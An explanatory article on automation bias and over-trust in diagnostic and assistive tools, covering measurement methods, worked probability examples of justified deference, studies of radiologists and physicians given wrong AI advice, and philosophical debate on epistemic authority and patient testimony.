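# Deference to Automated Outputs in Assistive and Diagnostic Tools

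## Deference, over-trust and the tools in question

Deference to an automated output means accepting what a device or program reports instead of relying on one's own judgement or other available evidence. People do this every day with kitchen scales and satellite navigation, mostly with good reason. Researchers study it because devices are sometimes wrong and people often follow them anyway, even when other evidence in front of them points to the right answer. Such mistakes can be harmful when the tool diagnoses illness, advises on health, or helps disabled people see, hear, communicate or reach services.

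In a case of the first kind, a radiologist reads a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and rates how suspicious it looks using the categories of a standard scale called BI-RADS. A program has already put the wrong category on the screen. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, put 27 radiologists in this situation, and even very experienced ones often gave a wrong category too.

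In a case of the second kind, a blind person photographs a medicine box and asks a phone app how strong the tablets are. The app runs on a multimodal language model, an AI system that takes images as well as words and produces text. It replies fluently but gives the wrong dose. Researchers call a statement that is false or unsupported by the model's input a hallucination. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-week study of 20 blind and low-vision people in which some replies gave wrong doses, for example by confusing 100 mg with 200 mg.

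### Belief and behaviour

Over-trust means believing that an output, or a tool in general, is more reliable than it is, while deference is a behaviour. Someone may rate an app as trustworthy and still ring a relative before taking a tablet, and someone else may think poorly of a tool but follow it because checking is tedious. Surveys measure the belief, while experiments and usage records measure the behaviour, and inferring either from the other is risky.

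Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. It can lead to a commission error, which is acting on a wrong output, as when a radiologist adopts the wrong category from a tool. It can also lead to an omission error, which is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. For example, a doctor who would have spotted a dangerous pair of drugs unprompted might sign the prescription because the prescribing program raised no alert. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) studied both errors in this type of software.

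People also fail in the opposite direction. Under-reliance is rejecting or discounting an output that one would have done better to follow. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these things, lists some reasons for avoiding a tool, among them confidence in deciding without advice and a settled view that a program's advice is inferior. (Older papers often use "misuse" for over-reliance and "disuse" for neglect of a useful tool. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* traces that vocabulary to a 1997 analysis by Parasuraman and Riley.)

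Appropriate reliance, finally, means following the tool when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, as far as the available evidence allows. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* counts any acceptance of incorrect advice as over-reliance. By that definition, the blind person with the medicine box over-relied even if they had no way to discover the error. This is a fair description of the outcome, but we can learn little from it about whether the person judged badly.

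### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

How much deference a tool deserves depends partly on how often it is wrong, and in which direction. In a hypothetical example, a program screens 1,000 people for a disease that 10 of them have.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program flags the person | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Program does not flag the person | 1 | 891 | 892 |
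| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the program flags, here 9 of 10, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag, here 891 of 990, also 90%. Someone looking at a flag needs the positive predictive value, which is the probability that the flag is right. Here it is 9 of 108, or about 8%. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who do not have the disease, here 891 of 892, or 99.9%.

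Predictive values change with how common the disease is. In a specialist clinic where 500 of 1,000 patients have it, the same program would flag 450 of them and 50 of the others, so 90% of its flags would be right. But where the disease is rare, a person who hears that a screening program is "90% accurate" and concludes that 90% of its flags are right is badly over-trusting it.

Sensitivity and specificity also describe how well people perform when they work with a tool. Radiologists' sensitivity falls if they stop noticing cancers that the program leaves unmarked, and their specificity falls if they act on its false alarms.

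### From the cockpit to the clinic

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka coined the term "automation bias" in the 1990s, when aviation was automating navigation, fuel planning and fault detection, largely to reduce human error. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly scenarios designed to allow automation-related errors. They applied the term to omission and commission errors that come from using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". On their account, pilots make these errors because having an aid leads them to stop searching for information.

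*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on the joint research, described a test of that claim with 80 students. Each completed eight simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events and a wrong instruction for six others.

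Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. The aid still helped overall, as students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it.

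The students followed the aid too far even though they underrated it. Afterwards they estimated that it had been right about 81% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. From a survey showing their mild scepticism, no one would have guessed that only one student resisted all six wrong instructions. Still, students who thought the aid made them more accurate tended to make more errors of both kinds. These were undergraduates earning course credit on a repetitive task, so the error rates themselves do not transfer to pilots or doctors. In a further experiment, Skitka found no significant difference in errors between two-person crews and people working alone.

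Medical researchers took up the question later. In 2012 Kate Goddard and colleagues published a systematic review that is still a standard reference, and Goddard's doctoral thesis explains the method in detail. They found 13,821 papers and included 74, with aviation and healthcare as the main fields. Their best-known result is that wrong advice from decision-support software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

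That figure rests on only four of the 74 studies. Three concerned the reading of electrocardiograms (traces of the heart's electrical activity). The fourth compared nurses checking computer-generated medication orders with nurses checking handwritten ones, a task quite different from taking advice. Participants who saw the erroneous computer output made errors in 231 of 427 decisions (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) in groups that did not see it. Pooling the studies gives a risk ratio of 1.26, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.11 to 1.44. The 26% is therefore a relative increase, and the absolute difference is about 12 percentage points. The studies date from 1995 to 2009, well before today's image-reading systems and language models, so their result is not a sound estimate of those tools' effects.

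In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. The emphasis has shifted slightly since the cockpit studies, from failing to look for evidence to failing to give it weight. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence of the bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and add that its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. In one randomised experiment they describe, 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions, and were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correction took extra effort or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. It is less clear whether the fluent prose of language models makes the bias worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and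 clinical reasoning, calls this a plausible concern that none of the studies it identified had tested directly.

### How researchers measure deference

The simplest measure is agreement with wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation study in breast imaging, counted a trainee's answer as automation bias if it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion.

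Agreement with an erroneous output doesn't by itself show deference, because people also make mistakes unaided, and a case that misleads a program may well mislead a person too. In Goddard's pooled data, people who received erroneous output made the wrong decision 54% of the time, but people who didn't receive it still did so 42% of the time. An experimenter who studied only the first group would have attributed all 54% to the software, rather than about 12 percentage points. Agreement with correct advice doesn't by itself show deference either, since the person may have already known the answer.

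Researchers therefore need to know what people would have decided without the tool. They can have a separate group judge the same cases unaided, as in the four pooled experiments, or have the same people judge each case twice. Reader studies, in which clinicians judge a fixed set of images or cases with and without the tool, may use either method.

When the same person answers before and after seeing a tool's advice, researchers can count how often they switch from a correct answer to the tool's incorrect one. Goddard calls these switches "negative consultations" and considers them the clearest measure of automation bias. They made up between 6% and 11% of cases in the four studies she found with similar designs. One of these, by Friedman and colleagues in 1999, also counted improvements, and found that consulting the software turned a wrong diagnosis into a right one in 12% of cases and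 a right one into a wrong one in 6%. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first unaided and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on display. The rate of negative consultations was about 7%.

Before-and-after designs have their own problems, because people who judge a case twice may change their minds even without advice. Committing to a first answer may also make them defend it more than they would in ordinary work, where the output is often on the screen from the start.

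The percentages also depend heavily on the denominator. Goddard's 6% to 11% is a share of all cases, including those in which the advice was right and those in which the person was wrong from the start, and no switch to wrong can happen in either. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) avoids this by looking only at cases in which the person and the AI start out on opposite sides of the right answer. If the person is right and the AI wrong, keeping the answer is correct self-reliance and changing it is over-reliance. If the person is wrong and the AI right, changing is correct AI reliance and keeping is incorrect self-reliance. Two ratios follow, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also uses under slightly different names:

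relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

Suppose a doctor works through 200 cases. In 20 of them, her first answer is right but the tool then gives wrong advice. She keeps her answer in 12 of those cases and switches to a wrong one in 8. Her relative self-reliance is therefore 60% (12 ÷ 20), while her rate of switches to wrong answers across all cases is only 4% (8 ÷ 200), which sounds much more reassuring. Self-reliance also has to be read together with AI reliance, because a doctor who always ignored the tool would score 100% on the first and zero on the second.

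Other common measures record how far people move towards the tool, whether or not they should. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the tool's answer. For numerical estimates researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves towards advice, from 0 for no movement to 1 for full adoption. A pathologist who first estimates 40% tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of advice of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier findings that people move about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and that general practitioners assessing cancer risk with an AI moved about 54%. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that such measures describe reliance,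 and that appropriate reliance is harder to measure because it means both accepting good advice and refusing bad advice. Some researchers avoid this difficulty and ask only whether a person does better with the tool than alone. Hospitals often want to know this, but the result can hide a good deal of deference, as it did with Skitka's students, who did better with the aid while following most of its wrong instructions.

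### Who can check

Checking an automated output independently can require time, effort, help or a particular sense. A radiologist who doubts a suggested category mostly needs time and attention to look at the mammogram again or ask a colleague. With other health tools, time and attention may not be enough. A risk score may draw on patterns that no clinician can see in the image, and a member of the public who asks a chatbot about a symptom usually lacks the training to judge the reply.

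The user of an assistive tool may lack the sense needed to check its output. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), a study of text descriptions that help blind and low-vision people with 3D modelling, notes that these users cannot independently confirm whether AI-generated visual content is accurate. They have workarounds, but these work only for some errors. Blind users surveyed for *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) had encountered captions that mistook garlic powder for turmeric, a pair of boots for food and frozen shrimp for frozen chicken. Smell should reveal the first error and touch the second, but a sealed bag of shrimp is harder to check, and a dose in flat print cannot be smelled or felt. More than half of the participants nevertheless checked product captions with a sighted person "rarely" or less often. This could be over-trust, but it could equally be because asking someone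 takes time and gives up some privacy.

Automation bias involves discounting information that contradicts the tool. A blind person using an app to read a medicine box may have such information, such as a remembered dose or a pharmacist's instructions, and may wrongly set it aside. Without any, the person can still over-trust the app, but this is not automation bias. Researchers also need a first, unaided answer to measure whether someone switches from a correct answer to a wrong one. Someone who cannot see the box may have no first answer to give, which is one reason research on assistive tools relies so much on diaries, interviews and surveys.

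## When following a device is the right decision

Someone who follows an output that turns out to be wrong may still have made a good decision. Deference is justified when the evidence a person has, or could reasonably get, makes the device's answer the best one to act on. That depends on how often the device and the person are each right, whether they tend to make the same mistakes, and what else the person knows.

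### A worked example

Suppose a clinician is right 80% of the time about a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has a certain disease, and a device is right 90% of the time. Suppose too that their errors are independent, so the device is no likelier to be wrong in the cases the clinician gets wrong than in any others. Multiplying the percentages gives four possibilities:

| | Device right (90%) | Device wrong (10%) |
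|---|---|---|
| Clinician right (80%) | 72% | 8% |
| Clinician wrong (20%) | 18% | 2% |

On a yes-or-no question, the two disagree only when exactly one of them is right. That happens in 26% of cases (18% + 8%), so:

probability that the device is right when they disagree = 0.18 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 69%

Without other information, the clinician should follow the device. If she always does, she will replace a correct answer with a wrong one in 8% of all cases, which is within the 6% to 11% range that Goddard found in experiments. She will also correct her own mistake in 18% of cases. Sensible deference can therefore produce a fair number of switches from right to wrong answers, so researchers need to know how accurate the clinician and the device are before they call those switches bias.

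Now suppose she also has a test result that the device did not use, and that this result is five times as likely when the device is wrong as when it is right. Before the result, the odds that the device was right were 0.18 to 0.08, or 2.25 to 1. The result divides those odds by five, giving 0.45 to 1. The probability that the device is right is now 0.45 ÷ 1.45, or about 31%, so she should keep her own answer.

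A clinician who believes the device is 98% accurate will wrongly follow it here. She starts with odds of 0.196 to 0.016, or 12.25 to 1, that the device is right. The test result lowers them only to 2.45 to 1, which still gives the device about a 71% chance of being right. Her only mistake is the 98% figure. Urging her to look harder at the test result would not help, because she has already noticed this contrary evidence and given it the correct weight.

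Another clinician might know that the device is 90% accurate but give too little weight to the test result, treating it as only 1.5 times as likely if the device is wrong as if it is right. He puts the chance that the device is right at 60% and also follows it. His error is automation bias in the strict sense, whereas the first clinician's is over-trust. An experiment that only counted how often clinicians agreed with wrong advice could not distinguish the two errors.

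The 69% is also an average over two kinds of disagreement. If only 10% of patients have the disease, and each party is as accurate with ill patients as with healthy ones, the device is right in 20% of the cases where it flags a patient the clinician thinks is healthy. It is right in 95% of the cases where it clears a patient she thinks is ill. A 20% chance of a serious disease may still be a good reason to order another test, even if she thinks the flag is probably wrong.

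### Where the accuracy figure comes from

All of this assumes that someone knows how accurate the device is. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) explains why accuracy is difficult to establish, using programs that identify plasma cells in bone marrow samples to help diagnose multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Developers score such a program against labels supplied by experts, but experts disagree about borderline cells, and a majority vote hides the disagreement. A reported accuracy of 94% therefore means 94% agreement with a particular set of labels.

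Average accuracy can also be misleading. Plasma cells may make up only 1% to 15% of a sample. If they make up 5%, a program that never identifies one is still 95% accurate, but it is useless for detecting them. A program may also do well on typical plasma cells and fail on the abnormal forms that are most common in aggressive disease. The clinician in the example needs to know how often the device is right in cases like the one in front of her, which may differ from its overall accuracy.

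A displayed confidence level can help if it is calibrated, meaning that the device is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Gitau notes that modern image classifiers tend to be overconfident, and that many programs show only the winning answer, so a cell rated 52% likely to be a plasma cell may appear as "plasma cell". If a clinician who is right 80% of the time could see a calibrated 52%, she should usually keep her own answer, because the device would be right in only about 21% of their disagreements.

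### When person and device make the same mistakes

The clinician's and the device's errors are rarely independent, since a blurred image is hard for both to read, and a program trained on clinicians' labels can learn their mistakes. In the next table, the clinician is still right 80% of the time and the device 90%, but how often both are wrong on the same case varies.

| Both wrong | They disagree | Device right when they disagree | Shared answer right when they agree |
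|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 26% | 69% | 97% |
| 6% | 18% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 100% | 89% |

The more a clinician and a device make the same errors, the stronger the case for following the device when they disagree. The clinician can correct the device only where it is wrong and she is right, and there are fewer such cases when their errors overlap more. In the last row there are none. Shared errors also make agreement less reassuring, as does seeing the output before forming a view, because she may then be doing little more than repeating it.

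Further evidence also has to be new. If the device had already taken the test result into account, a clinician who then divided the odds by five would be counting that result twice.

### When the user has no view of their own

The blind person with the medicine box may have no judgment of their own that conflicts with the app's reading. If the app reads doses correctly 90% of the time and the person knows nothing else relevant, this reading has a 90% chance of being right. They then have to decide whether to act on it, check it or leave the tablets alone.

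Whether to follow a device without checking its output depends on how much time, effort, help or sensory ability the check requires. Suppose an app gives the right dose 90% of the time, a wrong dose would do 100 units of harm on whatever scale the person likes, and the time and privacy lost by ringing a sighted friend to check amount to 5 units. The call removes a 10% chance of 100 units of harm, so it is worth 10 units and the person should make it. Someone who believes the app is 98% accurate will value the call at only 2 units and skip it. If the call took 15 units of time and privacy, skipping it would be reasonable even at 90% accuracy, although doing so would sometimes lead to a wrong dose.

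Experience may not correct a person's belief that an app is 98% reliable. They will notice when it describes boots as food, but may never find out that it misread a dose. If they judge the app by the errors they notice, they will overestimate its reliability.

### The broken leg

*Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), by the psychologist Paul Meehl, gives the best-known argument for overriding a formula. In Meehl's example, a formula accurately predicts whether a certain man will go to the cinema on a given evening. Tonight it gives a high probability, but an observer knows that the man has just broken his leg. The observer should disregard the formula because it doesn't account for such a rare event. In the terms of the worked example, the observer's evidence is strong enough to outweigh almost any prior odds.

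Meehl did not think that this rescued clinical judgement in general. His book reviewed about 20 comparisons between clinicians and statistical formulas, and the clinicians were never clearly better. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes Meehl's preface of 1996, by which time there were 136 such studies and no more than 5% favoured the clinician. (The rest include ties as well as wins for the formula.)

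The standard reply to the broken-leg case is that people find too many exceptions. In a 1989 paper quoted on CogSci Summaries, a website of digests, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl accept that a clinician who detects a rare fact may beat the formula, but add that clinicians left to themselves "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'". According to *Personality Measurement Clinstix*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Minnesota, clinicians who are allowed to override the formula do worse than the formula alone, and the formula keeps its advantage even when clinicians have extra information, such as impressions from an interview.

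A clinician can remember real successes from overriding a formula and still be doing harm overall. In a hypothetical example, a formula is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. The clinician spots 10 genuine exceptions (broken-leg cases) among its errors and corrects them all. She also overrides it in 50 cases that only look exceptional, where it was right 45 times and wrong 5 times. Her overrides gain 15 correct answers and lose 45, leaving her with 870.

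Her mistake is the reverse of automation bias, because she treats weak evidence against the device as strong. In the first example, if a test result were only 1.5 times as likely when the device was wrong as when it was right, the device would still have a 60% chance of being right. A clinician who thought the result was five times as likely would override the device and usually be wrong.

The studies behind this reply mostly compared people's predictions with those of fairly simple formulas, for example on whether a prisoner would break parole, so they don't establish how often a radiologist should overrule an image reader. They do give a reason to distrust a general feeling that this case is different. A clinician who can name a decisive fact, and knows that the device did not have it, has a much stronger reason to overrule the device.

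### A device that is much better than the person

In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* that is a modern counterpart to Meehl's comparisons. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft AI's announcement of the study, reports that the company's system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

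Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) described an earlier version of the system and the test in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. The physician or system starts with a few sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file supplies only the findings requested, and generates plausible results for tests the original doctors never ran. A second model grades the final diagnosis against a physician-written rubric.

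MAI-DxO has a single language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, another chooses the tests that would best distinguish between them, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The other two monitor costs and check for consistency. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. An ordinary language model focused on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests.

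In the 2025 version, 21 physicians with a median of 12 years' experience averaged 20%, and the researchers did not let them look anything up. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that doctors in practice can consult textbooks and colleagues, and that 21 generalists were too few to support broad conclusions. The *Science* study partly answers the first objection. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), physicians scored 22% without references and 36% with them, so looking things up closed only a small part of the gap. The comparison still left out the specialist teams to whom a generalist would refer such cases.

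When a generalist and MAI-DxO disagree about one of these hard cases, both may be wrong, because the questions are open-ended. If their errors were independent and they never gave the same wrong answer, the system would be right in about 76% of their disagreements, the physician in 9%, and neither in 16%. The physician's share would be even smaller if the same cases tended to be hard for both. A physician who never deferred would be wrong in nearly all of these disagreements. Some experiments have found radiologists making a similar mistake by giving AI too little weight.

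The case for deferring is weaker with ordinary patients. All the patients in the 304 hard cases were ill, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system diagnoses disease in healthy people. The *Science* study also did not measure what happens to patients. Lapid (2026) reports in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* that the researchers will next test the system in emergency waiting rooms at Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital. Angelo (2026) reports in *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians in the ER* that an older OpenAI model did better than emergency doctors in an earlier comparison by physicians from Harvard and the same hospital.

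### Should a better source replace one's own reasons?

The worked example treats the device's answer as one piece of evidence among others. Some philosophers argue that a sufficiently good source should have a stronger role. Joseph Raz developed the idea for political and practical authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), and Linda Zagzebski extended it to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). Applied to belief, the argument runs roughly as follows:

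1. On some kinds of question, another source is right more often than the person is.
2. A person who weighs the source's answer against their own reasons will sometimes overrule it, and will lose accuracy overall by doing so.
3. The person's aim is to believe what is true.
4. The person should therefore let the source's answer replace their own reasons, instead of adding it to them.

The broken-leg research is the best evidence for the second premise, which is a claim about how well people weigh evidence. But the premise is false of the clinician who correctly gives her test result a factor of five. She is right in 69% of such cases when she weighs the evidence, compared with 31% if she let the device replace her reasons.

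Probably the most serious objection comes from Jennifer Lackey, who argues that people who set aside all their own reasons have no way to notice an outrageous error. Raz's distinction between clear mistakes and great ones partly answers this. A long sum may be out by thousands without anyone noticing until they redo the addition, while a trivial slip may be obvious at a glance. A person can defer in general and still reject clear mistakes. This works for an app that describes boots as food, but it offers little protection against a doubled dose, which is a much greater mistake but harder to notice.

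Raz and Zagzebski were writing about people, and philosophers disagree about whether a machine can fill the same role. In 2020, Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens approached the question using the idea of an epistemic peer, someone about as well informed and capable on a question as oneself. When two doctors of equal standing disagree, each can ask for the other's reasons and look for a flaw in them. Many machine-learning systems give no reasons that a clinician can examine, so when she disagrees with one, she can't tell whether she or the machine is wrong. Grote and Berens worried that this would undermine her authority and push her towards deferring just to be safe.

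Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argued in 2021, however, that people can be justified in trusting an opaque system if there is good evidence that it is reliable. The worked example partly supports them, since the 69% figure doesn't depend on an explanation from the device. An explanation would still be useful if it showed what the device had overlooked, because that is how a clinician would recognise a broken leg.

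Andrea Ferrario and colleagues argued in 2024 that expertise requires understanding, which AI systems lack, so accuracy alone cannot make them experts or authorities. Even if that is right, people can sensibly defer to things that lack understanding. A nurse who feels a forehead and then believes the thermometer is not treating it as an expert.

In 2022, Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel made the more practical proposal of treating a diagnostic AI as a second opinion and consulting another human when it disagrees with the clinician. Suppose the colleague is also right 80% of the time, with independent errors. If the colleague sides with the clinician, the probability that the device is right falls from 69% to 36%. If the colleague sides with the device, it rises to 90%. In either case, the answer the colleague supports is more likely to be right. However, doctors with similar training make similar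 mistakes, so a colleague's agreement is usually weaker evidence than in this example.

### When an output displaces what people know about themselves

Patients often know things that no device has recorded. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, argue that clinicians can wrong patients by letting an output displace that knowledge. They draw on Miranda Fricker's concept of testimonial injustice, in which prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. Their main example is NarxCare, a US program that scores patients' risk of opioid misuse. The argument has four steps:

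1. Some facts that matter to treatment can reach the clinic only through what the patient says.
2. When a high score contradicts the patient, clinicians tend to believe the score and discount the patient.
3. Humans have meaningful control of a medical AI system only if the whole arrangement, people included, responds to the relevant reasons of those involved, and patients are among them.
4. Where scores displace testimony, then, clinicians wrong patients as people who know things, and human control is inadequate even if a doctor makes the final decision.

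On this view, a more accurate score would not solve the problem, because the missing facts were never in the data. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio add that clinicians may come to treat patients as mere sources of data, and that patients whom clinicians repeatedly dismiss may lose confidence in their ability to contribute. Other patients may keep quiet because they expect nobody to listen. The evidence for this silence is thin, and Pozzi and Santoni de Sio present it mainly as a plausible consequence. They also concede that testimony may matter much less in radiology, where the image contains most of the information.

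The strongest objection is that patients misremember, and a few who want opioids will lie, so a clinician who believes a score over a patient has not necessarily given the patient too little credit. Doctors also dismissed patients long before risk scores existed, and a good score might sometimes vindicate a patient whom a prejudiced doctor would have ignored. This limits the second and fourth steps, but the central point still holds. A patient's account is evidence, like the test result in the worked example, and a clinician who gives it no weight because a score already exists has made an error of probability as well as a moral one.

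Reynolds and Timpe's *Disability and Social Epistemology* argues that people regularly give disabled people's testimony less weight than it deserves. Research suggests that most wheelchair users experience the chair as a source of freedom and self-determination, so the common intuition among non-disabled people that life in a wheelchair must be terrible is a poor guide. Reynolds and Timpe acknowledge that testimony is harder to rely on when people with cognitive disabilities cannot easily communicate in words. Someone else then has to interpret what they want, and may bring in the assumptions that the testimony was supposed to correct.

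In *Symposium Introduction*, Shew uses the word "technoableism" for accounts of technology that treat disability as a problem for devices to solve, and calls for less deference to experts from outside disabled communities. A critic could reply that disabled people can't learn everything they need to know from experience. Blind people are the best judges of whether an app is useful to them, what they want from it and how much time and effort it takes to check its output, but this doesn't tell them whether the tablets in a box are 100 mg or 200 mg.

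Listening to disabled people does not always mean trusting devices less. Shew describes an Australian woman with severe epilepsy whose brain implant warned her of seizures, so she could plan her days and drive again. The company that made the implant ran out of money and advised users to have theirs removed. She pleaded to keep hers, but it was removed.

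## Experiments that give clinicians wrong advice from image readers and classifiers

Researchers can test deference by giving clinicians deliberately wrong advice along with evidence that contradicts it. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran an unusually pure version of this test in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*. They gave physicians meaningless labels for 60 fictitious patients and, after each treatment decision, told them whether the patient had recovered.

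### Sixty patients with meaningless labels

The physicians imagined they were treating a rare disease with a drug still in development. They learned that an AI had classified 30 patients as "highly sensitive" to the drug and 30 as "lowly sensitive". For each patient, they saw only this label, chose whether to give the drug, and then saw the outcome. At the end, they rated how well the drug worked for each group, from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective).

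In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, regardless of their label. The drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so Vinas and colleagues took 50 as the correct rating. In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| Experiment and label | Patients given the drug | Average rating | Correct rating |
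|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1, "lowly sensitive" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| 2, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2, "lowly sensitive" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The labels in the first experiment would have harmed real patients. The average physician treated fewer of the 30 patients labeled "lowly sensitive", and about five fewer of them recovered as a result.

Acting on a label also changes the evidence a physician sees. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, about 65% of all "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of all "lowly sensitive" ones. A physician who compared these totals would conclude that the AI was right, although the whole gap came from the physician's choices about whom to treat. The useful comparison is between treated patients with each label, who recovered equally often.

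In the second experiment, the totals were the same for both labels, but the average physician gave the drug and then saw a recovery about 16 times with "highly sensitive" patients and only 8 times with "lowly sensitive" ones. People tend to credit a treatment when they use it often and patients often get better, an error psychologists call an illusion of causality. Physicians had to look at untreated patients to find out that the drug was useless, and they left only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

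Physicians who gave more of the drug to "lowly sensitive" patients also rated it as more effective for them, with correlations of 0.40 in the first experiment and 0.57 in the second. These correlations would appear if giving more doses inflates the rating, but also if physicians gave more of the drug because they already thought it was working.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that some of this deference may have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing else about the disease, and doctors learn to use established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Nobody told them how often the AI was wrong or whether anyone had validated it. The small number of patients each physician treated partly supports this defence. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. In groups that small, chance alone would produce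 a gap of 10 percentage points or more in recovery rates about half the time. After 60 patients, a physician who began by trusting the labels would have had some reason to doubt them, but hardly enough to abandon them.

The defence is weaker for the useless drug. The average physician left about 19 "lowly sensitive" patients untreated, and about 13 of them recovered. If the drug had added 47 points to the chance of recovery, only about four would have recovered. But some physicians may have misunderstood the question. Anyone who took "effectiveness" to mean the share of treated patients who recovered would have answered 70 in both experiments, which is close to the average ratings for "highly sensitive" patients. That reading doesn't explain why physicians rated the same drug about 20 points lower for patients with the other label.

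The experiments also had no group of physicians who saw the same labels from a human source, so they can't show that the AI persuaded people. In 2025 the same researchers had found the same pattern among anonymous internet users with labels that weren't attributed to an AI, so the effect may apply to labels in general. The physicians came from Prolific, an online survey platform, and reported their own profession. In a clinic they would have had medical histories, test results and colleagues to consult, so the percentages in the table are a poor guide to ordinary practice. But a label could still shape the evidence against it wherever clinicians use a classifier to decide whom to treat.

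### Wrong suggestions about images

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to categorize mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the AI. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%.

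Those differences are very large, but the radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the experiment can't show how often they would have misjudged the 12 cases without advice.

A newer mammography study, published in the journal *Radiology* in July 2026, includes the missing comparison between reading with and without AI. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues asked ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to read the same 60 cases twice. They read them first alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that on the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI.

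The AI's false alarms had no such effect. On 14 healthy cases where the AI had marked something, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when working alone, but only two did with the AI, even though it had put three marks on the images. Those marks had low suspicion scores, of 35% or less, which may have reassured the readers. In this study, experienced readers made many more omission errors with the tool, but no more commission errors.

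Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' gaze settled on the images slightly less often with the AI than without it (0.44 times a second, down from 0.47) and for slightly less time (0.54 seconds, down from 0.56). These changes seem too small to explain why the readers lost almost half their sensitivity. The readers may have looked at many of the cancers and dismissed them because the AI hadn't marked them, but ten readers and 14 cancers are too few to establish this. In a Milan study, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

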